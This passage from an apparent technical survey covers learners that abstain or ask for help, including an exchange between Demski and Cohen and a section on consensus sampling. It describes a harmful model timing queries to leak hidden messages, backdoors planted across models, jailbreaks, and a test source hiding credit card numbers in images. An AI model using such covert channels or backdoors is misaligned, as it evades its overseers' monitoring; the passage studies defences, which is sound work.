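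Cortes and colleagues study a learner that sees the correct answer only when it doesn't abstain. If each mistake adds a loss of 1 and each abstention adds a loss of c, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best of K experts by at most √(2(c² + 1)·T·ln K). With c = 0.1, K = 1,024 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 374. It combines mistakes and abstentions, so it does not limit either of them separately.

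### Random inputs

Unanimity can require far fewer queries when no adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose each input is drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and the class contains every threshold. The learner queries only when a new input lands between the largest known positive and the smallest known negative. A query in round t therefore means that the new input is closer to the true threshold than any earlier input on its side. At most two of the first t inputs can be the closest on their side, and every order of those inputs is equally likely, so the chance of a query in round t is at most 2/t. Adding these bounds over T rounds gives at most about 2·ln T expected queries, or about 28 in a million rounds. The learner doesn't need to know the input distribution and uses no prior weights.

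This argument extends to other classes through their star number, s. At most s of the first t inputs can have answers that would still be in doubt if the learner knew all the other answers, because such inputs form a star around the true hypothesis. The chance of a query in round t is therefore at most s/t, and the expected number of queries over T rounds is at most about s·(1 + ln(T/s)).

If the star number is infinite, random inputs may not reduce the number of queries at all. For single-point functions on a continuous interval, any new input might be the positive point, so a learner that requires unanimity queries in every round. A learner that always answered "negative" would almost certainly never be wrong, because a random input has no chance of hitting one particular point. The following table compares classes of 1,024 hypotheses. The random-order column gives average counts when each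 input arrives once. For the single-point functions, it also assumes the positive point is equally likely to be in any position.

| Class | Worst order | Random order | Inputs chosen by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1,023 | at most about 14 | 10 |
| Single-point functions | 1,023 | about 512 | 1,023 |
| Parity functions on 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 |

*On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the unanimity rule for a fixed training set. The learner receives m random labelled examples, then classifies new examples from the same source without learning further. Its performance depends on its coverage, the share of new examples it answers. For thresholds, the argument above gives an expected coverage of at least 1 − 2/(m + 1), so 199 training examples are enough for 99 per cent. For single-point functions on an interval, coverage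 stays at zero however large the training set is.

Coverage measures how often a learner answers without abstaining once it has stopped learning. A learner with 99 per cent coverage would abstain about 10,000 times in a million rounds. The online learner makes only about 28 queries because each one narrows the range still in doubt.

### Inputs the learner chooses

A learner that can choose its questions can look for the most informative ones. One simple strategy is to ask about the input that splits the surviving hypotheses most evenly. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, describe Dasgupta's 2004 result that this strategy needs at most on the order of m·log|H| queries if the best possible strategy always identifies the true hypothesis within m queries.

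The proof compares the best strategy with one that always asks the question that splits the surviving hypotheses most evenly. Suppose n hypotheses survive and the best strategy always receives the answer most of them give. It has to remove n − 1 hypotheses in m queries, so at least one of its questions has (n − 1)/m or more hypotheses on the minority side. The most even split has at least as many on its minority side, so each query removes at least a fraction 1/m of the hypotheses the learner still has to eliminate. About m·ln|H| queries are therefore enough.

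Price and Zhou use a class with both good and poor questions to illustrate the value of choosing queries well. A version with 1,024 hypotheses has 1,024 inputs that each single out one hypothesis, plus ten inputs that give the hypothesis's number in binary, so querying those ten identifies the true hypothesis. A learner that picks randomly among disputed inputs would at first choose one of the ten about once in 103 queries, and most of its other queries would remove only one hypothesis. An adversary choosing the inputs could force 1,023 queries by leaving the binary ones until last.

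Price and Zhou also prove that it is NP-hard to find strategies that are always within a factor of c log|H| of the optimum, for a small enough constant c. So if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method can remove the logarithm in general.

The main result covers cases where even the best hypothesis is wrong on a small fraction of inputs. The learner knows how often each input occurs and can ask about any of them. When a hypothesis gives a wrong answer, the learner lowers its weight but doesn't remove it. The learner also chooses randomly among many informative inputs, so that an adversary can't put all the errors where it will ask. If the permitted extra error is at least a constant multiple of the best hypothesis's error, the number of queries is again within about a factor of log|H| of the optimum, up to constant changes in both error levels. This bound counts only queries, since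 the learner doesn't have to act until it has finished asking.

### Random inputs with an adversary's additions

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced the mixed setting described earlier, in which abstaining on the adversary's inputs is free. For a class of VC dimension d, their learner makes on the order of d²·log T mistakes and d counted abstentions when it knows the source of the random inputs. When the source is unknown, they obtain a combined total of about √(T·log T) mistakes and counted abstentions for classes of VC dimension 1. A 2025 thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects inaccuracies in these proofs and adds a learner for randomly corrupted labels.

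Blanchard and colleagues later reduced the d² to d for a known source. Their learner can be illustrated with thresholds. Assume random inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let g be the width of the gap still in doubt. The learner measures its uncertainty as 1 + T·g. When an input lands in the gap, it works out what this number would become after each possible answer. It abstains if both results are more than three-quarters of the current number, and otherwise gives the answer that would leave the wider gap.

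Both results can exceed three-quarters only if g is less than 1/T. In a run of a million rounds, the learner therefore guesses whenever the gap is wider than a millionth. Each wrong guess at least halves the gap, and after at most 22 mistakes the gap is so narrow that the learner always abstains on inputs that land in it. Over the whole run, fewer than one random input on average would land in a gap narrower than a millionth, so an input that does land there probably came from the adversary.

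Unanimity does well on thresholds in this setting too. It makes no mistakes and has about 28 counted abstentions on average, even if the learner doesn't know the source, because correctly labelled insertions can only narrow the gap. But the count leaves out abstentions on inserted inputs, and an adversary can keep inserting inputs into the gap and make the learner ask every time. Leaving them out suits one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, a processor that can start work early by guessing which instructions come next, because it loses nothing by waiting on an inserted input. A person who has to answer each query would still spend time on the inserted ones.

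Other classes are much harder to learn when the source is unknown. The lower bound of Blanchard and colleagues uses hypotheses that each label one path through a tree as positive. For example, the learner might see a thousand batches of a thousand inputs, with each batch drawn at random from the thousand branches at the next fork on the true path. Only one branch in each batch is positive, and any of the batches could be the one that came from the random source. If the learner always guesses "negative" on a new branch, it makes up to one mistake per batch, or several hundred in all. If it always abstains when in doubt, it abstains several hundred times per batch. It can't guess only in the batch that counts, because it can't tell which one that is.

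The same trade-off holds when the learner doesn't see the correct answer after abstaining. Blanchard and colleagues handle this case by keeping all the inputs without their labels and narrowing the set of hypotheses only after mistakes, which the learner always sees.

### Asking before an irreparable mistake

A low mistake rate may not be enough if a single mistake could be catastrophic. If each of the 141 mistakes allowed by random checks had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether would be less than one in a thousand. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round and compares the learner's result with a mentor's. The learner receives feedback only when it asks the mentor what to do.

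"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that without further assumptions, any learner must either ask in a constant fraction of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper then assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, where mistakes are recoverable, and that an action the mentor would take for one input is nearly as safe for very similar inputs. Its learner asks for help when it has not seen the mentor take its planned action on a similar enough input. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's shortfall compared with the mentor and the fraction of rounds in which it asks both tend to zero, though the total number of queries may still grow without limit.

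In that model, the learner's actions do not affect later inputs. A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, 2025), removes this restriction and covers environments where an action may permanently change what happens next and the learner can never restart. Under comparable assumptions about the mentor and about similar situations, both the total shortfall in reward and the number of queries grow more slowly than T.

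### Imitation in a changed environment

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an imitator that may have to stop without being able to ask for help first. It trains in one environment and then acts in another, where the same actions may have different effects. It has recordings of an expert's situations and actions from the first environment, but only of the situations from the second, like dashcam footage that shows the road but not the steering. The expert's policy belongs to a known finite class and, in the simplest case, is deterministic.

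The learner picks one policy that fits the training data and a set of other fitting policies as validators. It acts while all the validators agree with its policy and stops at the first disagreement. This rule requires unanimity only within a sample of the version space, and a small sample is enough. If the learner draws K validators at random and the expert's policy comes from the same distribution, each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree. The probability that the expert's policy is the only one to disagree at that point is therefore at most 1/(K + 1). The learner doesn't know which policy is the expert's, so Goel, Pei and Wang use a result from game theory to find a way to draw validators that works for every candidate.

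The theorem bounds the chance that the learner stops during a run in the training environment, and the extra cost it incurs in the new environment before it stops. With n recordings of each kind and a class of |Π| policies, both bounds scale roughly as √(ln|Π|/n). Cost is measured as a fraction of the largest possible total, and the length of a run does not appear separately in the bounds. For 1,024 policies and 30,000 recordings of each kind, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the learner stops in at most 6.5 per cent of training runs and that its extra cost is at most 28 per cent of the maximum. Reducing both bounds to about a tenth of their size would take roughly a hundred times as many recordings.

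These limits barely restrict how often the learner stops in the new environment. If the change is large enough, the learner may stop at the start of every run and still satisfy them. Goel, Pei and Wang bound the stopping rate there only when the two environments are similar. They also consider handing control to the expert when the learner stops, and bound the extra cost over the whole run, including any that arises after the handover because of the learner's earlier actions. The learner does not update its policy using the expert's actions after a handover, so one handover doesn't make later ones less likely.

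If the expert acts randomly, one disagreement proves little. The learner instead adds up the differences between its policy's probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any total passes a limit. The general bound for this case requires about 32 times as many labelled recordings to halve the error, compared with four times for a deterministic expert. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that some classes require at least eight times as many, even when each run has only one step.

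## When the true hypothesis is missing or its prior weight is misjudged

Most of the query bounds so far assume that one hypothesis in the class is exactly right. If the best one is only nearly right, its first error can eliminate it, and a learner that requires unanimity may then give wrong answers without asking. A learner that allows for such errors can keep a good approximation, but it can no longer avoid all mistakes. If the true hypothesis is in the class but has less prior weight than expected, the query bound rises by an amount that depends on the rule. Lengthening the true program by ten bits adds about 139 queries to the logarithmic bound at β = 0.05, but multiplies a bound proportional to 1/w by 1,024.

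### One exception to a good rule

Suppose the class contains 1,024 thresholds, where hᵢ labels every input up to i "positive". The person's labels match h₆₀₀ except on input 300, which they label "negative". No threshold fits all of these labels, though h₆₀₀ gets only one wrong.

If input 300 arrives first, the thresholds disagree, so a unanimity learner queries. The answer "negative" removes every threshold from h₃₀₀ upwards, including h₆₀₀. The 299 remaining thresholds all label inputs 301 to 600 "negative", so the learner never asks about these 300 inputs and gets them all wrong.

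If the learner sees the correct answer after every round, its first such mistake removes all the remaining thresholds, and the enumeration algorithm reports that the true hypothesis was never in the class. If it sees answers only after queries, it never discovers this, because h₂₉₉ fits every answer it receives. Unanimity does not need feedback on the learner's own answers under realizability, but here that feedback is the only way to detect the problem.

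The mass-threshold rule fails in the same way if its posterior eliminates any hypothesis that makes an error. With equal weights and β = 0.05, the learner queries on input 300 and discards h₆₀₀. If the inputs arrive in a different order, it can keep h₆₀₀ by luck. For example, if it has already seen "positive" at 290, only ten of the 735 surviving thresholds predict "negative" at 300, so it answers "positive" without querying. That answer is wrong, but the learner keeps h₆₀₀ unless it then sees the correct answer.

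### Allowing hypotheses to err

The learner can instead assume that even the right hypothesis errs occasionally, for example with a probability of 1 per cent in each round. An error then divides a hypothesis's weight by 99 relative to those that were correct. After the exception at 300, h₆₀₀ has 1/99 of the weight of h₂₉₉. One answer between 301 and 600 makes their weights equal again, and a second gives h₆₀₀ 99 times the weight of h₂₉₉.

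This recovery can begin with a mistake. Suppose input 450 follows input 300. The thresholds that correctly predict "positive" hold only 1.9 per cent of the posterior, so a learner with β = 0.05 answers "negative". If it then sees the correct answer, those thresholds' share rises to about 66 per cent.

The number of queries follows from the argument used for weighted majority voting. Let r be the factor by which an error reduces a hypothesis's weight, so r = 1/99 here. Let w now be the prior weight of the best approximation, and let m be the number of errors it makes in the run. A query leaves at most 1 − β(1 − r) of the total weight, and a mistake leaves at most β + (1 − β)r. With feedback after every round,

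Q·ln(1/(1 − β(1 − r))) + M·ln(1/(β + (1 − β)r)) ≤ ln(1/w) + m·ln(1/r).

For 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and β = 0.05, the most queries this allows are:

| Factor r | Best hypothesis never errs | Errs once | Errs three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (errors refute) | 135 | no limit | no limit |
| 1/99 | 136 | 227 | 408 |
| 1/2 | 273 | 301 | 355 |

Allowing for rare errors adds almost nothing to the query limit if no errors occur. A milder penalty starts with a higher limit, but each error then adds only about 27 queries, compared with about 91 when r is 1/99.

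These limits are useful only if the approximation makes few errors in total. If it is wrong in 1 per cent of a million rounds, m is 10,000, and the limit for r = 1/99 exceeds 900,000 queries.

### A fixed number of exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the correct labels differ from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs. They call this the l-bias assumption. The learner knows l but not which hypothesis is nearly right or where the exceptions are.

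For some finite classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often can be forced to make at least l mistakes. The class in Zhang and Chaudhuri's theorem contains a single hypothesis. Without exceptions, the learner would need no queries at all. With exceptions, an adversary can keep presenting new inputs and choose its response as follows:

- If the learner queries, the adversary reveals the answer that the hypothesis gives, and all the exceptions are still to come.
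- If the learner gives the hypothesis's answer, the adversary makes this input an exception, so the learner is wrong.
- If the learner gives the opposite answer, the adversary sides with the hypothesis, and the learner is wrong again.

A learner that stops querying therefore makes at least l mistakes. The argument extends to any class with infinitely many inputs, because the adversary can choose one hypothesis and ignore the others. Enlarging the class to include every possible exception doesn't help either, because a learner that requires unanimity may then have to query on every new input.

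For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, the minimum rises to l + d mistakes. One such class contains every function that gives "positive" everywhere except on at most d inputs. With l further exceptions, up to l + d inputs may be negative, and the adversary can use each one to cause a mistake. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that choosing answers at random does not help, because the adversary can push the learner's expected number of abstentions above any limit if the learner keeps its expected number of mistakes below l, or below l + d for these infinite classes.

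These minimums are also enough to make the number of abstentions finite. For a finite class H and k permitted mistakes, with k at least l, the optimal algorithm applied to the enlarged class has at most

e(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k + 1 − l))

queries and mistakes combined, where e is about 2.718. The exponent is the same as in the earlier limit from Sayedi and colleagues, but with k − l in place of k. In effect, the learner must set aside l mistakes for the exceptions and can use only the rest to save queries.

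For 1,024 hypotheses and three exceptions, the formula gives:

| Mistakes permitted | Queries and mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | no limit |
| 3 | 11,134 |
| 4 | 434 |
| 5 | 164 |
| 8 | 77 |

The proof counts the patterns of answers that the enlarged class can produce. Over t questions, each original hypothesis can produce at most C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, l) patterns, which is the number of ways to place up to l exceptions. This number grows slowly enough to limit the number of questions even though the enlarged class is infinite. Using the count directly lowers the limit for three permitted mistakes from 11,134 to about 4,100.

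For an infinite class of Littlestone dimension d, and k at least l + d, the limit is

(k + 1)·e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − l − d)).

With d = 1 and l = 3, the bound is about 110,000 for four permitted mistakes and about 280 for nine. It can be very loose. For example, if the class consists of the functions with at most one negative input, a learner allowed four mistakes can answer "positive" on every new input and finish after four mistakes with no queries.

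A person who departs from the best model once in a thousand decisions will do so about a thousand times in a million different situations. None of these bounds then applies unless the learner is allowed at least a thousand mistakes.

### Answers that are only approximately right

When answers are numbers, a hypothesis can be slightly wrong everywhere instead of completely wrong on a few inputs. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extend the KWIK model to this case by allowing an approximation error. They show that an efficient learner in the new model can still be used to build an efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn rewards. They also find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard model, even on simple problems.

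With a small change, the enumeration algorithm still works for a finite class that contains only an approximately correct model, provided the feedback has no random noise. Suppose ten models predict the travel time on a road, and one of them is always within five minutes of the real time. The learner discards a model only when its error exceeds five minutes. If the surviving predictions span at most ten minutes, the learner answers with the midpoint, which is within five minutes of the best model's prediction and so within ten of the real time. If they span more than ten minutes, it queries, and at least one model must be more than five minutes off and is discarded. Nine queries are therefore still enough, but the answers are only guaranteed to be within twice the approximation error.

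The learner loses more with linear functions, because errors add up when it combines answers, as they also do when answers are random. Repeating a query averages out random noise but not approximation error, so the learner may have to ask about inputs it could otherwise have worked out.

### When the weight is wrong

Even if the class contains the true hypothesis, a learner may need to know that hypothesis's prior weight, w. By the earlier theorem, the top-set rule keeps the true hypothesis with probability at least 1 − α/w, but Cohen and colleagues write that estimating w is "something we cannot offer general guidance on", because it depends entirely on the prior.

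Overestimating w can remove the theorem's guarantee, while underestimating it loosens the bound on queries. Suppose the designers estimate w at 10⁻³ and set α to 10⁻⁴, but w is really 10⁻⁶. The ratio α/w is then 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The truth may be outside the top set from the first round, and if heavier hypotheses agree on a wrong answer, the imitator gives it without asking. If the designers instead estimate w at 10⁻⁹ and set α to 10⁻¹⁰, the truth has at least a 99.99 per cent chance of staying in the top set. But their bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is a billion times larger than if they had set α to a tenth of the real w, which is 10⁻⁷.

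A learner that discards every hypothesis with weight below δ has a similar problem. If δ is greater than w, it discards the true hypothesis before the first round. Under the mass-threshold rule, the designers can choose β without knowing w if they can tolerate a few mistakes. A lower w raises the upper bounds on queries and mistakes, but the bounds still hold.

The prior weight of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Cohen and colleagues observe that changing the programming language changes the relative lengths of programs, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing a language. A program written for one general-purpose language will run in another if it comes with a translator, so its shortest version can grow by at most the translator's length, but that can be hundreds or thousands of bits.

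If the new language makes the true program c bits longer, w falls by a factor of 2^c. The effect on each bound is:

| Bound | Effect of c extra bits | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass threshold, β = 0.05, no noise | adds c·ln 2/β | 139 more | 1,386 more |
| Unanimity after discarding hypotheses below δ = w | multiplies by 2^c | about 1,000 times | about 10³⁰ times |
| Top set, α = w/10, no noise | multiplies by 2^(2c) | about 10⁶ times | about 10⁶⁰ times |
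| Top set, α = w/10, random answers (sum of cubes) | multiplies by 2^(4c) | about 10¹² times | about 10¹²⁰ times |

Kosoy's ratio ε/δ also grows by a factor of 2^c, unless the harmful programs become longer too.

Reweighting a fixed finite class does not affect unanimity, but the designers still have to choose the class, and leaving a hypothesis out has the same effect as giving it zero weight. Suppose the class contains every program of up to L bits. A new language that makes the true program ten bits longer may push it out of the class. To be sure of keeping it, the designers would have to allow ten more bits from the start, which makes the class and its enumeration bound about a thousand times larger. This is the same factor of 2^c that a change of language can introduce into the prior, with c = 10.

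### Demski and Cohen on the top hypotheses

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued in an online exchange with Michael Cohen that the top-set approach needs more than ordinary realizability. The true hypothesis must also stay among the leading hypotheses, such as the top hundred. He considered this unrealistic because no hypothesis that a computer could use would predict everything about a person correctly.

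His example is a person called Sally, who has many small preferences that nobody could infer from one another. One harmless model of her, Ted, happens to be right about flowers, and a harmful model, Jerry, happens to be right about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to Sally, Ted's posterior weight falls and it may drop out of the top set. The harmful models that remain can then agree on a wrong answer.

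This could happen quickly. Suppose Ted and Jerry start with equal weight and α is 0.001. Sally always chooses butter, and Jerry gives that choice a probability of 0.9, while Ted gives it 0.5. Each time the imitator asks about butter, the odds shift towards Jerry by a factor of 1.8, and after twelve queries only Jerry is left in the top set. The imitator then stops asking, so it won't discover that Ted was right about flowers. If Ted were the true model, the theorem would limit the chance of this to 0.2 per cent, but Ted is only an approximation, so the theorem gives no limit.

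Cohen replied that the example treats harmless and harmful models differently. If a harmful model can contain information about butter, there should also be a harmless one that does, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of the two kinds. He accepted that a method generating only a few hypotheses might miss the harmless version, and said he had no method that reliably includes one.

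Demski replied that if no hypothesis is true, there may be no single best one. The leading hypothesis can keep changing forever, and nothing limits how low the weight of a good approximation may fall in the meantime. Cohen thought this mattered less in a run of finite length, where one harmless model will be the best at the end. That model's weight can't have been extremely low at any point, or it would have had trouble recovering, so a small enough α would have kept it throughout. He also expected an intelligent system to generate new hypotheses, such as one that combines what Ted and Jerry know.

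Cohen's argument about finite runs shows that a suitable α exists, but the designers would have to choose it before knowing which model would finish best. Combining models can restore realizability, but it lowers the prior weight of the right model. If Sally has 40 independent yes-or-no preferences and each takes one bit to describe, including every combination reduces the weight of the right one by a factor of 2⁴⁰. That adds about 555 queries to the logarithmic bound at β = 0.05, but multiplies a bound proportional to 1/w by about a trillion.

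They also disagreed about whether the method could work with neural networks. Like Christiano, Demski expected it to multiply the computation needed, because ordinary training produces one network at a time. Repeated training runs might also produce the same harmful model every time. Cohen thought that any search capable of finding a good model must evaluate diverse alternatives, and that the learner could keep the next-best ones, but he did not claim to know how to extract them from a network.

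Demski mainly worried that a harmful hypothesis could choose when to trigger a query and use the timing to send a message. Cohen answered that each hypothesis can do this only once before the answer refutes it. Picking one moment out of about a million conveys 20 bits, which he considered too little to be dangerous. Demski preferred to assume that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could exploit any such channel.

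### Assuming that enough models are safe

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) instead assume that at least s of k fixed models are safe, without knowing which. A safe model is one that rarely produces unsafe outputs. None of the models has to be exactly right about anything, and there is no prior to misjudge.

For each prompt, the algorithm makes up to R attempts to produce an output:

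1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a candidate output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives this candidate.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the candidate with that probability.

The algorithm abstains if it accepts nothing in R attempts. Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and the models give a candidate probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25. The two smallest average 0.025 and all three average 0.1, so the algorithm accepts the candidate with probability 0.025/0.1 = 0.25. If only one model gives a candidate nonzero probability, the acceptance probability is zero.

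In a single attempt, the chance of returning a given output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over any s models, including the safest ones. Over R attempts, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. The guarantee holds for every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one.

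With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each output with a probability equal to the lowest that any model assigns it, and otherwise abstains. This is the imitator's rule applied to a fixed set of models instead of the top set. It has the same weakness as unanimity, since one adversarial model can force the algorithm to abstain by assigning zero probability to everything the others might produce.

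A larger s prevents this veto if most of the models are safe and they overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to some of the same outputs. In Kalai and colleagues' example, two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever the third model does, each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least 0.1, so the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Getting this chance below 1 per cent takes 44 attempts, which raises the risk limit to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

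This limit applies to each prompt separately. The models don't learn from abstentions, so the algorithm has no equivalent of a total query count. With ten attempts per prompt, it might abstain on 35 per cent of prompts indefinitely.

In what they call a sanity check, Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images containing hidden messages. For each of 30 prompts, two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and it abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The test was easy because both ordinary sources used the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and because the third gave its own image a probability of 1, which made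 it conspicuous.

They also bound the kind of leak that worried Demski. The unsafe models can influence each response by at most log₂(R + 1) bits (two bits when R is 3), but leaks can accumulate over many responses.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that assuming that s of the k models are safe is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". Independent development makes the assumption more plausible for some dangers than for others. To break the assumption with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. But some jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training, already work on many models.

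Overlap is also hard to obtain for long texts, because even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same passage. Their overlap can shrink exponentially as the passage gets longer. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when the possible answers are tightly constrained, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.
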